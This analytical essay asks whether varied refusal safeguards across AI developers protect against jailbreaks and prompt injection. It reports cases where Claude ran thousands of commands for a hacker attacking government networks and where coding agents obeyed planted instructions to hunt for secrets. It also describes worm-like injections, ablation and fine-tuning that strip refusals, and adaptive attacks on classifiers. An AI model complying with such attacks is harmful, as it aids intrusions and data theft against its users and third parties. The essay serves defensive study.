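Suppose that five developers each run a model, and that a given attack has a 10% chance of breaking any one of them. If the models are identical, the attack breaks all five or none, so the chance that at least one breaks and the chance that all break are both 0.1. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least one breaks is

**1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41**

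and the chance that all five break is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The expected number of broken models is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 either way. Variety leaves the average unchanged and spreads the same failures over more attacks.

| Models the attacker needs to break | Chance if the models are identical | Chance if they fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10% | 41% |
| At least 2 | 10% | 8.1% |
| At least 3 | 10% | 0.86% |
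| At least 4 | 10% | 0.046% |
| All 5 | 10% | 0.001% |

Variety among models helps an attacker who needs only one of them, as in Schneier's remark about a network's weakest machine, but hinders an attacker who needs more. The hindrance is slight when the attacker needs two models and enormous when the attacker needs five. Real groups of models probably fall between the two columns, because some attacks are hard for every developer to stop.

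The value of variety also depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of broken models. If each broken model does the same damage, the expected damage is the same whether the models are identical or independent. Variety reduces it only if several failures together are worse than the same number on separate occasions, perhaps because nobody has a working model to switch to. Suppose each of five models has a 0.1 chance of being broken, and damage grows as the square of the number broken, so one broken model does 1 unit of damage and five do 25. The expected damage is then 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 for identical models and 0.7 for independent ones.

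### Safeguards in sequence

A single company can place five safeguards in series, so that a harmful request has to get past all of them. Only the last row of the table applies here. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, five identical safeguards let through 1 attack in 10, while five independent ones let through 1 in 100,000. Variety doesn't help any attacker in this case, because breaking just one safeguard gains them nothing.

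Using diverse safeguards can still inconvenience users. Littlewood and Strigini noted that each extra intrusion detector adds false alarms, ownership costs and delays. If five safeguards each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, they block 2% in total when they are identical, but 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, when they are independent.

Models from competing developers are normally alternatives rather than layers, so a user can choose any one of them. Results from layered safeguards therefore don't show that variety between developers would make people safer.

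### People who need only one model

An attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs only one capable model to give it, and the same is often true of a longer crime. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report on research by Gambit Security, an Israeli company, about an unknown hacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks. Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands.

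According to Claims Journal (2026), Gambit said the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. OpenAI said its tools had refused. If OpenAI is right, its refusals didn't prevent the attack, because the hacker already had help from Claude. If Gambit is right, a second model made the hacker's work easier.

An attacker who runs their own AI agents can use the same compliant model against every target, so a large number of victims doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker broke many models. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* describes three groups of attackers who ran their own agents against more than 100 companies, with a success rate of about 10%. One group made 1,139 of the 1,269 attempts.

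The 41% figure assumes that any of the five models would serve the attacker's purpose, which is often wrong because models differ in ability. If only two can do what the attacker wants, the chance of breaking at least one of those two falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If only one can, variety among the models doesn't change this attacker's chance of success.

A weak model can still be useful to an attacker who also has a strong one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on requests for programs with deliberate security flaws, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. A strong model wrote a sound program, then a weaker model tried to add the flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best, because it usually lacked the ability. Together they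 succeeded 43% of the time.

These models are now old, and another language model judged the programs. But the experiment shows how an attacker can benefit from differences between models without jailbreaking the strong one, since each request to it is harmless. Jones and colleagues pointed out that the advantage comes from models with complementary strengths, not from copies of one model. Giving the strong model an unusual refusal mechanism wouldn't prevent this attack.

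Models also differ in how easy they are to break. An attacker's chance of breaking at least one can't be lower than their chance of breaking the easiest one. If one capable model breaks 90% of the time and four others 1% of the time, the chance of breaking at least one is 90% when the failures overlap completely and 90.4% when they are independent. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak each leading model suggest that protection is very uneven. Where protection is uneven, more variety among models would barely help an attacker who needs only one.

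### Attacks that need many models

An attacker who plants an instruction where many companies' agents will read it can't choose which models read it. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes an incident of this kind from August 2025, in which someone put malicious code into Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. On each victim's computer, the code looked for AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and gave any it found the same instruction to list files that might hold secrets.

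About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools, and about 15% had two or more. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Google's Gemini refused less often. Amazon's tool behaved similarly to Claude, which is unsurprising because it runs on Claude models. A company that used both Claude and Amazon's tool for safety would have had less variety than it thought.

The AI tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. They often failed because of faulty setup or limits on which folders they could search. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files stolen this way, while the whole attack exposed more than 2,000. Each additional computer gave the attacker a little more, so the harm from the AI tools was roughly proportional to the number that complied. Greater variety among the tools would have made an all-or-nothing result less likely, but would not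 necessarily have reduced the average amount stolen.

Harm can grow faster when an instruction spreads from agent to agent. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found self-copying instructions in June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an AI model built to attack other models. In the simplest example, an email assistant included the hidden instruction in its reply, where another assistant could read it. Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) adds that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations. The vulnerable models were all OpenAI's, so the finding doesn't show that such an instruction would spread between different developers' models.

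Running agents on different models could stop a malicious instruction from spreading among them. Suppose each infected agent passes the instruction to four others before someone stops it. If every agent runs the same vulnerable model, each infection causes four more. If the agents are evenly divided among five models and the instruction works on only one, each infection causes an average of 0.8 more, and the outbreak dies out.

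If the instruction works on two of the five models, each infection causes 1.6 more, so the outbreak can continue, but it can reach at most two-fifths of the agents. According to the table, the chance that an instruction works on at least two models is 8.1%, not much below the 10% for identical models. In this example, therefore, variety does more to limit the size of outbreaks than to prevent them. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, imagines an attacker who waits to launch a worm until most people have AI reading their email. Waiting makes sense only for an attacker who needs many victims.

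The weakness that lets an instruction spread may have little to do with refusal. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who wants to control most of the agents in a network. They ran 2,250 isolated trials with agents built on five models. The attack succeeded 63% of the time overall, and some models resisted it much better than others. But when the instruction arrived through third-party add-ons, the attack succeeded 82% of the time, and no model resisted it reliably. Isolating the agents from the rest of the computer stopped the attack completely, whichever model they used, but hardly anyone had turned this protection on.

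Agents from different developers also follow some of the same conventions. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found a malicious file of instructions for AI agents on a customer's computer. The company reproduced the attack with both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both are designed to follow such files, so the researchers said there was no bug to fix.

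Add-ons could carry an attacker's instructions to many companies at once. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the packages of AI agent skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained hidden or manipulative instructions, and 44% directed agents to send data out. These figures show that attackers are trying this route, but they don't measure how many models obeyed.

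### Defenders who need one model that holds

A defender who can choose among several models needs only one to hold, so an attacker has to break them all. Littlewood and Strigini call this a 1-out-of-N system, which keeps working as long as one of its N parts does. If two models each have a 10% chance of breaking, the chance that at least one holds is 90% if they are identical and 99% if they break independently. With five such independent models, it is 99.999%.

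These figures assume that the defender knows which model still resists the attack and can switch to it in time. A company that has built its software around one model may need weeks to switch, and the replacement may not be good enough for the work.

Defenders already rely on AI in emergencies. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face credited its own AI with an integral role in detecting and investigating the July 2026 breach, which OpenAI later linked to its agents. If the government had withdrawn that AI because of a jailbreak, as it did with Claude Fable 5, Hugging Face would have needed another model that wasn't vulnerable to the same jailbreak. It seems that no published incident shows defenders having to switch models during an attack, so this benefit of having different models is plausible but untested.

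### Attackers who try again

Most attackers can try more than once. The next table gives the chance of success after 50 different attacks, each with a 10% chance against every model.

| What the attacker needs | Identical models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| All five, with a different attack for each | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| All five, with a single attack | 99.5% | 0.05% |

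When attackers can keep trying, variety makes much less difference to an attacker who needs to break only one model, because that attacker will almost certainly succeed anyway. It also gives much less protection against an attacker who can break the five models separately. Variety remains a strong defence only against an attacker who must use the same text on all five. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues place real attackers between these extremes, because an attacker can combine a few inputs that each work on several models. For example, someone who plants a file might be able to include more than one instruction in it.

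The calculation treats attempts as independent, although an attacker who has failed 40 times may be making a request that the models refuse very reliably. On the other hand, attackers learn from their failures. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An attacker with a similar tool could write a separate attack for each of five models without much more work.

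OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol has one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injections. Making every model harder to break helps against every attacker in these tables. If each model's chance of breaking fell by the same factor, from 10% to about 1.7%, the chance of breaking at least one of five independent models would fall from 41% to 8%, which is lower than the 10% for the original identical models.

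### Open weights

An attacker who holds a model's weights often has a close to 100% chance of removing refusal. At 100%, both columns of the first table become 100% in every row, and variety makes no difference to any of these attackers.

Models with different refusal directions add almost no work for the attacker, who has to run ablation on each model separately even if they all refuse by the same mechanism. A model with an unusual mechanism might require a new procedure, but once someone published it, anyone could reuse it. Jones and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also remove refusal from open models, and it doesn't require the attacker to understand the mechanism.

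An attacker who needs one model can therefore do whatever the best open model makes possible, no matter how much the hosted models differ. Variety among hosted models can help this attacker only with tasks too hard for open ones. Even then, an open model without refusal could serve as the weaker partner in the kind of combination Jones and colleagues tested.

Having a model's weights doesn't let an attacker change a copy that somebody else is running. To hijack other companies' agents, the attacker needs text that works on those agents' models, though they can test it on their own copy for as long as they like without anyone noticing. Using different models can still help these companies, provided that text that works on one model doesn't also work on the others.

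### Assumptions that would reverse the answer

Variety protects against an attacker who needs two of the five models only when attacks rarely succeed. If each model breaks 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of breaking at least two is 47% for independent models and 30% for identical ones. Variety then helps this attacker, and protects only against one who needs three or more.

Unfamiliar methods might also make each model weaker. If they doubled the chance of breaking each model to 20%, the expected number of broken models would double to 1, and the chance that at least one breaks would reach 67%. All five would still break together only 0.03% of the time. Using different methods would then do more harm than good unless simultaneous failures were much worse than separate ones. How much worse they would have to be depends on how much the methods weaken each model.

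When AI agents trust one another, an attacker may be able to reach many models by attacking only one. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of an attacker who breaks into a single server and does subtle damage that corrupts all the others. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, many of which use a common protocol called MCP to connect to tools and exchange data. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, demonstrated attacks in which one agent passed a malicious instruction to the next as an ordinary task. The second agent carried it out because it trusted the first, although it might have refused the same instruction from an outsider.

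If fooling one agent is enough, the attacker can target whichever is easiest to fool, and a greater variety of models gives them more to choose from. One flaw was in a Google tool that could follow redirects to internal network addresses without checking them properly. Google fixed it by limiting which addresses the tool could reach. This fix works regardless of which model the agent runs on.

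## Can refusal be made different, and is the difference worth its cost?

Variety among models can help only if developers have more than one good way to stop harmful answers. They have at least five distinct ways. They can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, disrupt a model's harmful activations, spread refusal across longer answers, train the model to reason about a written policy, or check its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. These methods act at different points, so an attack that defeats one doesn't necessarily defeat another. A developer can also combine several in a single model, as an alternative to different developers using different methods.

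### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't give instructions it never learned. Before training, developers can search the text for terms connected with a dangerous subject, run a classifier on the documents that contain them, and discard those it flags. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biological weapons this way and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering didn't hurt the models' performance on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models resisted learning the missing material more than ten times as well as models protected only by later safety training.

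Filtering dangerous information out of the training data works even against an attacker who has the weights, because it doesn't depend on refusal. Ablation and jailbreaks stop a model from refusing, but they don't supply facts it never learned. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search engine, and an attacker could also get the missing facts from another model.

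Filtering training data suits only some subjects. Building a biological weapon requires specialised facts, whereas writing a phishing email takes the same skill as writing any other email. People who repair security flaws need much the same knowledge as people who exploit them, so a model without that knowledge would be less useful to defenders. A developer that finds a gap in its filter also has to repeat much of the training to close it.

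### Disrupting harmful activations

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), act while the model is writing. During training, the developer compares the model's activations with those of an unchanged copy. On harmful text, the training pushes the two sets of activations towards a right angle, where their cosine similarity is 0. On harmless text, it keeps them close together. Roughly, it minimises

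**max(0, cos(new, old)) on harmful text + distance(new, old) on harmless text**

A model trained this way tends to produce nonsense when it starts a harmful answer, because its activations no longer lead to the rest of the answer. This should help against jailbreaks that disguise the request, since the answer must still contain the harmful material.

Circuit breakers did badly against attackers who adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trained a language model to write jailbreaks and improve them after each failure. Its jailbreaks worked on the protected model for 100% of a standard collection of harmful requests. They concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't prepare a model for new ones, which is also a weakness of ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers also offer little lasting protection for open-weight models. O'Brien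 and colleagues noted that safeguards added after the main training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning.

### Refusals that survive ablation

Most models refuse in their first few words, often with a stock phrase, and ablation removes the direction that leads to that refusal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to give longer refusals that first discuss the subject in general terms, then decline and explain why. They aimed to spread the refusal signal over many tokens, so that removing one direction wouldn't remove all of it.

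After ablation, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for the original models. This suggests that a developer can change the refusal mechanism with fairly little effort, by changing the example answers. But the largest of the models had only 7 billion weights, and the attack was designed for ordinary refusals. An attacker who knew about the longer refusals could look for several directions, or compute them from later points in the answer. They could also fine-tune the model to comply. The method wasn't aimed at jailbreaks, so it does little to protect a hosted model.

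### Reasoning over a written policy

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) described OpenAI's method for training a model to reason about safety policies before answering. They gave a model requests with the relevant policy, and it wrote out its reasoning before each answer. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the reasoning and answers. They then trained the first model on the best examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall the policy. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the policy.

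A model that works out what a request means before deciding whether to help should be harder to fool with unusual wording. Cisco found some support for this when it tested 15 closed models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time with reasoning off and about 43% with it on. This result comes from one model, which remained easy to break, and it is evidence for reasoning in general, not for reasoning about a written policy.

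The same model still reads the attacker's text, reasons about it and writes the answer, so a jailbreak can mislead the reasoning too. In Yong and Bach's study, for example, models invented innocent explanations for harmful requests.

### Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs

A developer can leave the chatbot as it is and use other models to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such filters. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for every item. Other programs translate, reword and disguise the examples, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results.

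The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set level. Neither classifier has to be helpful to the user, so an appeal that works on the chatbot won't necessarily work on them. Anthropic can also change them without retraining the chatbot. CybersecAsia reports that Claude Fable 5 returned after its shutdown with an updated classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the jailbreak that led to the shutdown more than 99% of the time.

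Sharma and colleagues focused on jailbreaks that work for nearly every question in a dangerous field, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker gets a full answer to each question 60% of the time, they get full answers to all ten separate questions only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

To test the classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get the chatbot to answer ten questions about weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the 113 jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But the version they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic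 and required 23.7% more computation, but the same participants did not attack it.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the contestants' prompts with different layers in place. The prompts worked on 14% of attempts against the chatbot alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the chatbot and the input classifier, a good result for two filters with so much in common. Both learned from examples based on the same constitution, and in the version that people attacked, Anthropic had built both from the Claude model they protected. If the constitution had left out a dangerous subject, both would probably have missed it.

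The layers also shared ordinary software. One apparent success depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so replacing that classifier with a very different one would not have helped.

### When both filters see only half the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing found two general ways past the paired input and output filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or have the chatbot answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The filters looked complementary but failed for a common reason, which was that neither had access to both the prompt and the answer.

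These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues still considered them dangerous, because the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find other disguises that lower the score less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the whole exchange, then looked for arrangements that needed less compute. The table shows the results. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

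| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
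| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The evidence that the last system is more efficient is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the last system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop.

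### A second safeguard that makes different mistakes

The probe in the last system is a very simple classifier. It multiplies each of the chatbot's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a Gemma model with 46 layers would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

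They tested whether the probe makes a better partner for a classifier than another classifier does. For each pair, they combined the two scores as

**combined score = α × first score + (1 − α) × second score**

and chose the α between 0 and 1 that stopped the most jailbreaks. On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from human attackers, the probe and a small classifier together let through fewer attacks than two classifiers did, at lower cost. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

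This is probably the most direct evidence that forced diversity can work for safeguards against harmful requests. The probe and the classifiers were trained on mostly the same examples, but the probe takes activations as input and the classifiers take text, and that difference was enough to make their errors more independent. The test somewhat overstates how well every pair performs, because the researchers chose α using the same attacks on which they measured success. They also report how closely the scores agree, which is not quite the same as how often both safeguards miss an attack.

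The probe still depends on the activations of the chatbot it protects. If a jailbreak makes the chatbot represent a request as harmless, it may prevent a refusal and mislead the probe at the same time. But each developer has to train a probe for its own model, because another model's activations use different coordinates. If many developers adopted this design, their probes might differ from one another more than their text classifiers do.

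### Image classifiers trained to differ

Researchers working on image recognition tried deliberate variety years earlier. They used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and hoped that a slightly altered image that fooled one network would not fool the rest. Training networks separately wasn't enough, so they rewarded them for being different. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention four such methods:

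| Method | What the training encourages |
|---|---|
| ADP (2019) | The networks agree on the right answer but spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong ones |
| GAL (2019) | The networks are sensitive to different changes in the image |
| DVERGE (2020) | Each network resists the altered images that exploit the other networks' weaknesses |
| TRS (2021) | The networks are sensitive to different changes, and small changes affect each of them less |

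Such training could reduce transfer between the networks, but an attacker who knows about the whole ensemble can search for one image that fools all the networks at once, without relying on transfer. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues had already used small changes to images to beat combinations of weak defences, including some designed to complement one another. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke ADP in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), largely by running existing kinds of attack more thoroughly.

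Variety gave a clearer benefit when the attacker had to break the networks one by one. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, attackers needed substantially more distinct attacks to break the most varied group than the others, and that group kept an advantage as the attacks became stronger. It was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the least varied group, though this may be because some of the added designs were better at the task. The benefit of variety may therefore differ between an ensemble and a group of competing products, and refusal safeguards could be used in either.

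### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been close to zero, but the earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead had people and programs propose an attack, observe how well it worked, and improve it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

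The defences worked in different ways. Two that added instructions to the prompt failed as little as 1% of the time against fixed attacks but more than 95% of the time against adaptive ones. One that trained the model on examples of prompt injection went from failing 2% of the time to failing 96%. Three of the four separate filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. More than 500 people competed to break some of the defences. On a selected group of tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

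The same attack procedure worked on these defences even though they were different types. The differences may still have stopped a single attack text from working across defences, but this is unknown because the researchers tailored the attacks to each defence and didn't report whether the same text worked on all 12. A developer with an unusual safeguard might avoid jailbreaks written for its competitors' models, but couldn't expect the safeguard to withstand a determined attack on its own model.

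Nasr and colleagues also found that adding more filters didn't solve the problem, which seems to contradict Anthropic's results. The results differ partly because most of the filters Nasr and colleagues tested were small models designed to detect prompt injections, whereas Anthropic built much larger classifiers for a few dangerous subjects. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot normally sees only that it has blocked the answer, and may lose their account.

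However, some automated attacks have beaten Anthropic's filters. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first fully automated method to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and it also beat the input classifier on GPT-5. The method is another shared procedure, because it works on filters from two companies. It set off many warnings while it searched, so the researchers recommend that developers monitor groups of requests as well as single ones. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although the contestants had found none.

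Layered safeguards did very well against attacks built from published techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI combined more than 60 such techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it attributes the resistance of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to "several independent layers of protection". But it tested complete systems rather than individual layers, so the results don't show how independent the layers are. It also left out more expensive attacks that adapt to the model.

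### Varying refusal between copies

A developer that wanted an equivalent of address randomisation for refusal would need copies of a model that give the same answers to ordinary requests but respond differently to attacks. It could train several versions on different refusal examples. But if Angell and colleagues are right that jailbreaks exploit how a model represents text in general, those versions would share most of their weaknesses.

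Varying the filters would be easier, but the benefit depends on how the developer assigns them. Suppose a developer has ten filters, and every jailbreak gets past exactly one of them. If the developer picks a filter at random for each message, an attacker who sends the same jailbreak ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. With a single filter, only one jailbreak in ten would work, and resending the others would not help. Random assignment would therefore help an attacker who needs only one answer.

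If the company instead assigned one filter permanently to each business customer, an instruction planted where all the customers' agents would read it could affect only a tenth of them. Running all ten filters on every message would stop every jailbreak in this example, but it would also wrongly block more requests.

An attacker may also be able to defeat variation that they can't see. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke image classifiers that changed something at random for each image. They did so by searching for alterations that worked on average across the random changes. Nasr and colleagues obtained a similar result with a defence that runs an AI agent a second time on a hidden task and compares its actions. Secrecy helped, but not very much, since their attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the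 defence and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

Each variant would need testing too. Anthropic's final system went through about 1,736 hours of human attacks, so testing ten variants as thoroughly would take more than 17,000 hours.

### The price of a second method

Changing a model's safeguards can lead to wrong refusals as well as training costs. Removing knowledge from the training data may require a new model, while a probe costs very little once the examples exist. Wrong refusals can matter more than computing costs. On a service that handles 10 million ordinary requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 wrong refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, so chemists would be wrongly refused more often than most users.

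Testing takes a lot of work, partly because a simple test can rank safeguards in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 2% of the time on single prompts and 11% in conversations, while GPT-5.4 went from about 3% to 25%. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. A developer who compares two safeguards using only single prompts might therefore choose the one that does worse against attackers who persist over several turns. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* similarly reports that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

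The biggest drawback of variety may be that some developers end up with a weaker method. The best safeguards require skill and continuing work, and they don't come automatically with a more capable model. Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. According to FAR.AI, every vulnerability it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has working defences. Grok and Gemini would probably be safer if their developers copied what works elsewhere, even though this would make the leading models more alike.

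### Working out the break-even point

Suppose method A has a 0.05 chance of failing in a given year, meaning someone finds an attack that breaks every model using it. Method B has a 0.10 chance. Developers can all use A, or half can use A and half B. Breaking half the models does 1 unit of harm, and breaking all of them does *L* units.

If everyone uses A, the expected harm is 0.05 × *L*. If developers split and the methods fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Only A fails with probability 0.045, and only B with probability 0.095, so the chance of losing exactly half the models is 0.14. The expected harm is 0.14 + 0.005 × *L*. Splitting is better when

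**0.14 + 0.005 × L < 0.05 × L**, or **L > 0.14 / 0.045 ≈ 3.1**

Losing every model must therefore be more than 3.1 times as bad as losing half of them. If the methods share weaknesses and fail together with probability 0.03, the chance of losing exactly half is 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.09, so *L* must exceed 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5.

For any two methods with failure rates *a* and *b*, where *a* is the lower rate and *q* is the chance that both fail, the condition is

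**L > 1 + (b − q) / (a − q)**

| Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Chance that both fail | How many times worse losing every model must be than losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Anything below 5% | 2 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% (independent) | 3.1 |
| 5% | 10% | 3% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% (independent) | 5.8 |

If an attacker needs only one model, breaking half of them does as much harm as breaking all of them, so *L* is 1 and splitting never helps. If harm is proportional to the number of models broken, *L* is 2, and splitting at best makes no difference, when B is as good as A. If harm grows as the square of the number, *L* is 4. Splitting then helps if the methods fail independently, but not if they fail together 3% of the time. They must fail together less than 2.5% of the time, which means fewer than half of A's failures can coincide with failures of B.

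The cost of maintaining a second method also raises the threshold. If that cost equals 1% of the harm from losing half the models, it adds 0.01 / (*a* − *q*), which raises a threshold of 3.1 to 3.3 and one of 4.5 to 5. Nobody has published reliable values of *a*, *b* and *q* for real developers. The overlap is especially hard to estimate because attackers will look for weaknesses the two methods share.

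The calculation also assumes that each developer must choose between A and B. If every developer could use both, so that an attack had to defeat both, the expected harm would be 0.005 × *L* with independent failures and 0.03 × *L* with the larger overlap. Even the second figure is 40% lower than with A alone, and both are always lower than the harm from splitting. Using both would require more computing and lead to more wrongly refused requests. Filtered training data, circuit breakers, reasoning and separate classifiers can all protect the same model, so combining these safeguards generally makes more sense than dividing them among developers. The case for splitting is stronger when one model can't use both methods, as with two incompatible ways of training it to refuse.
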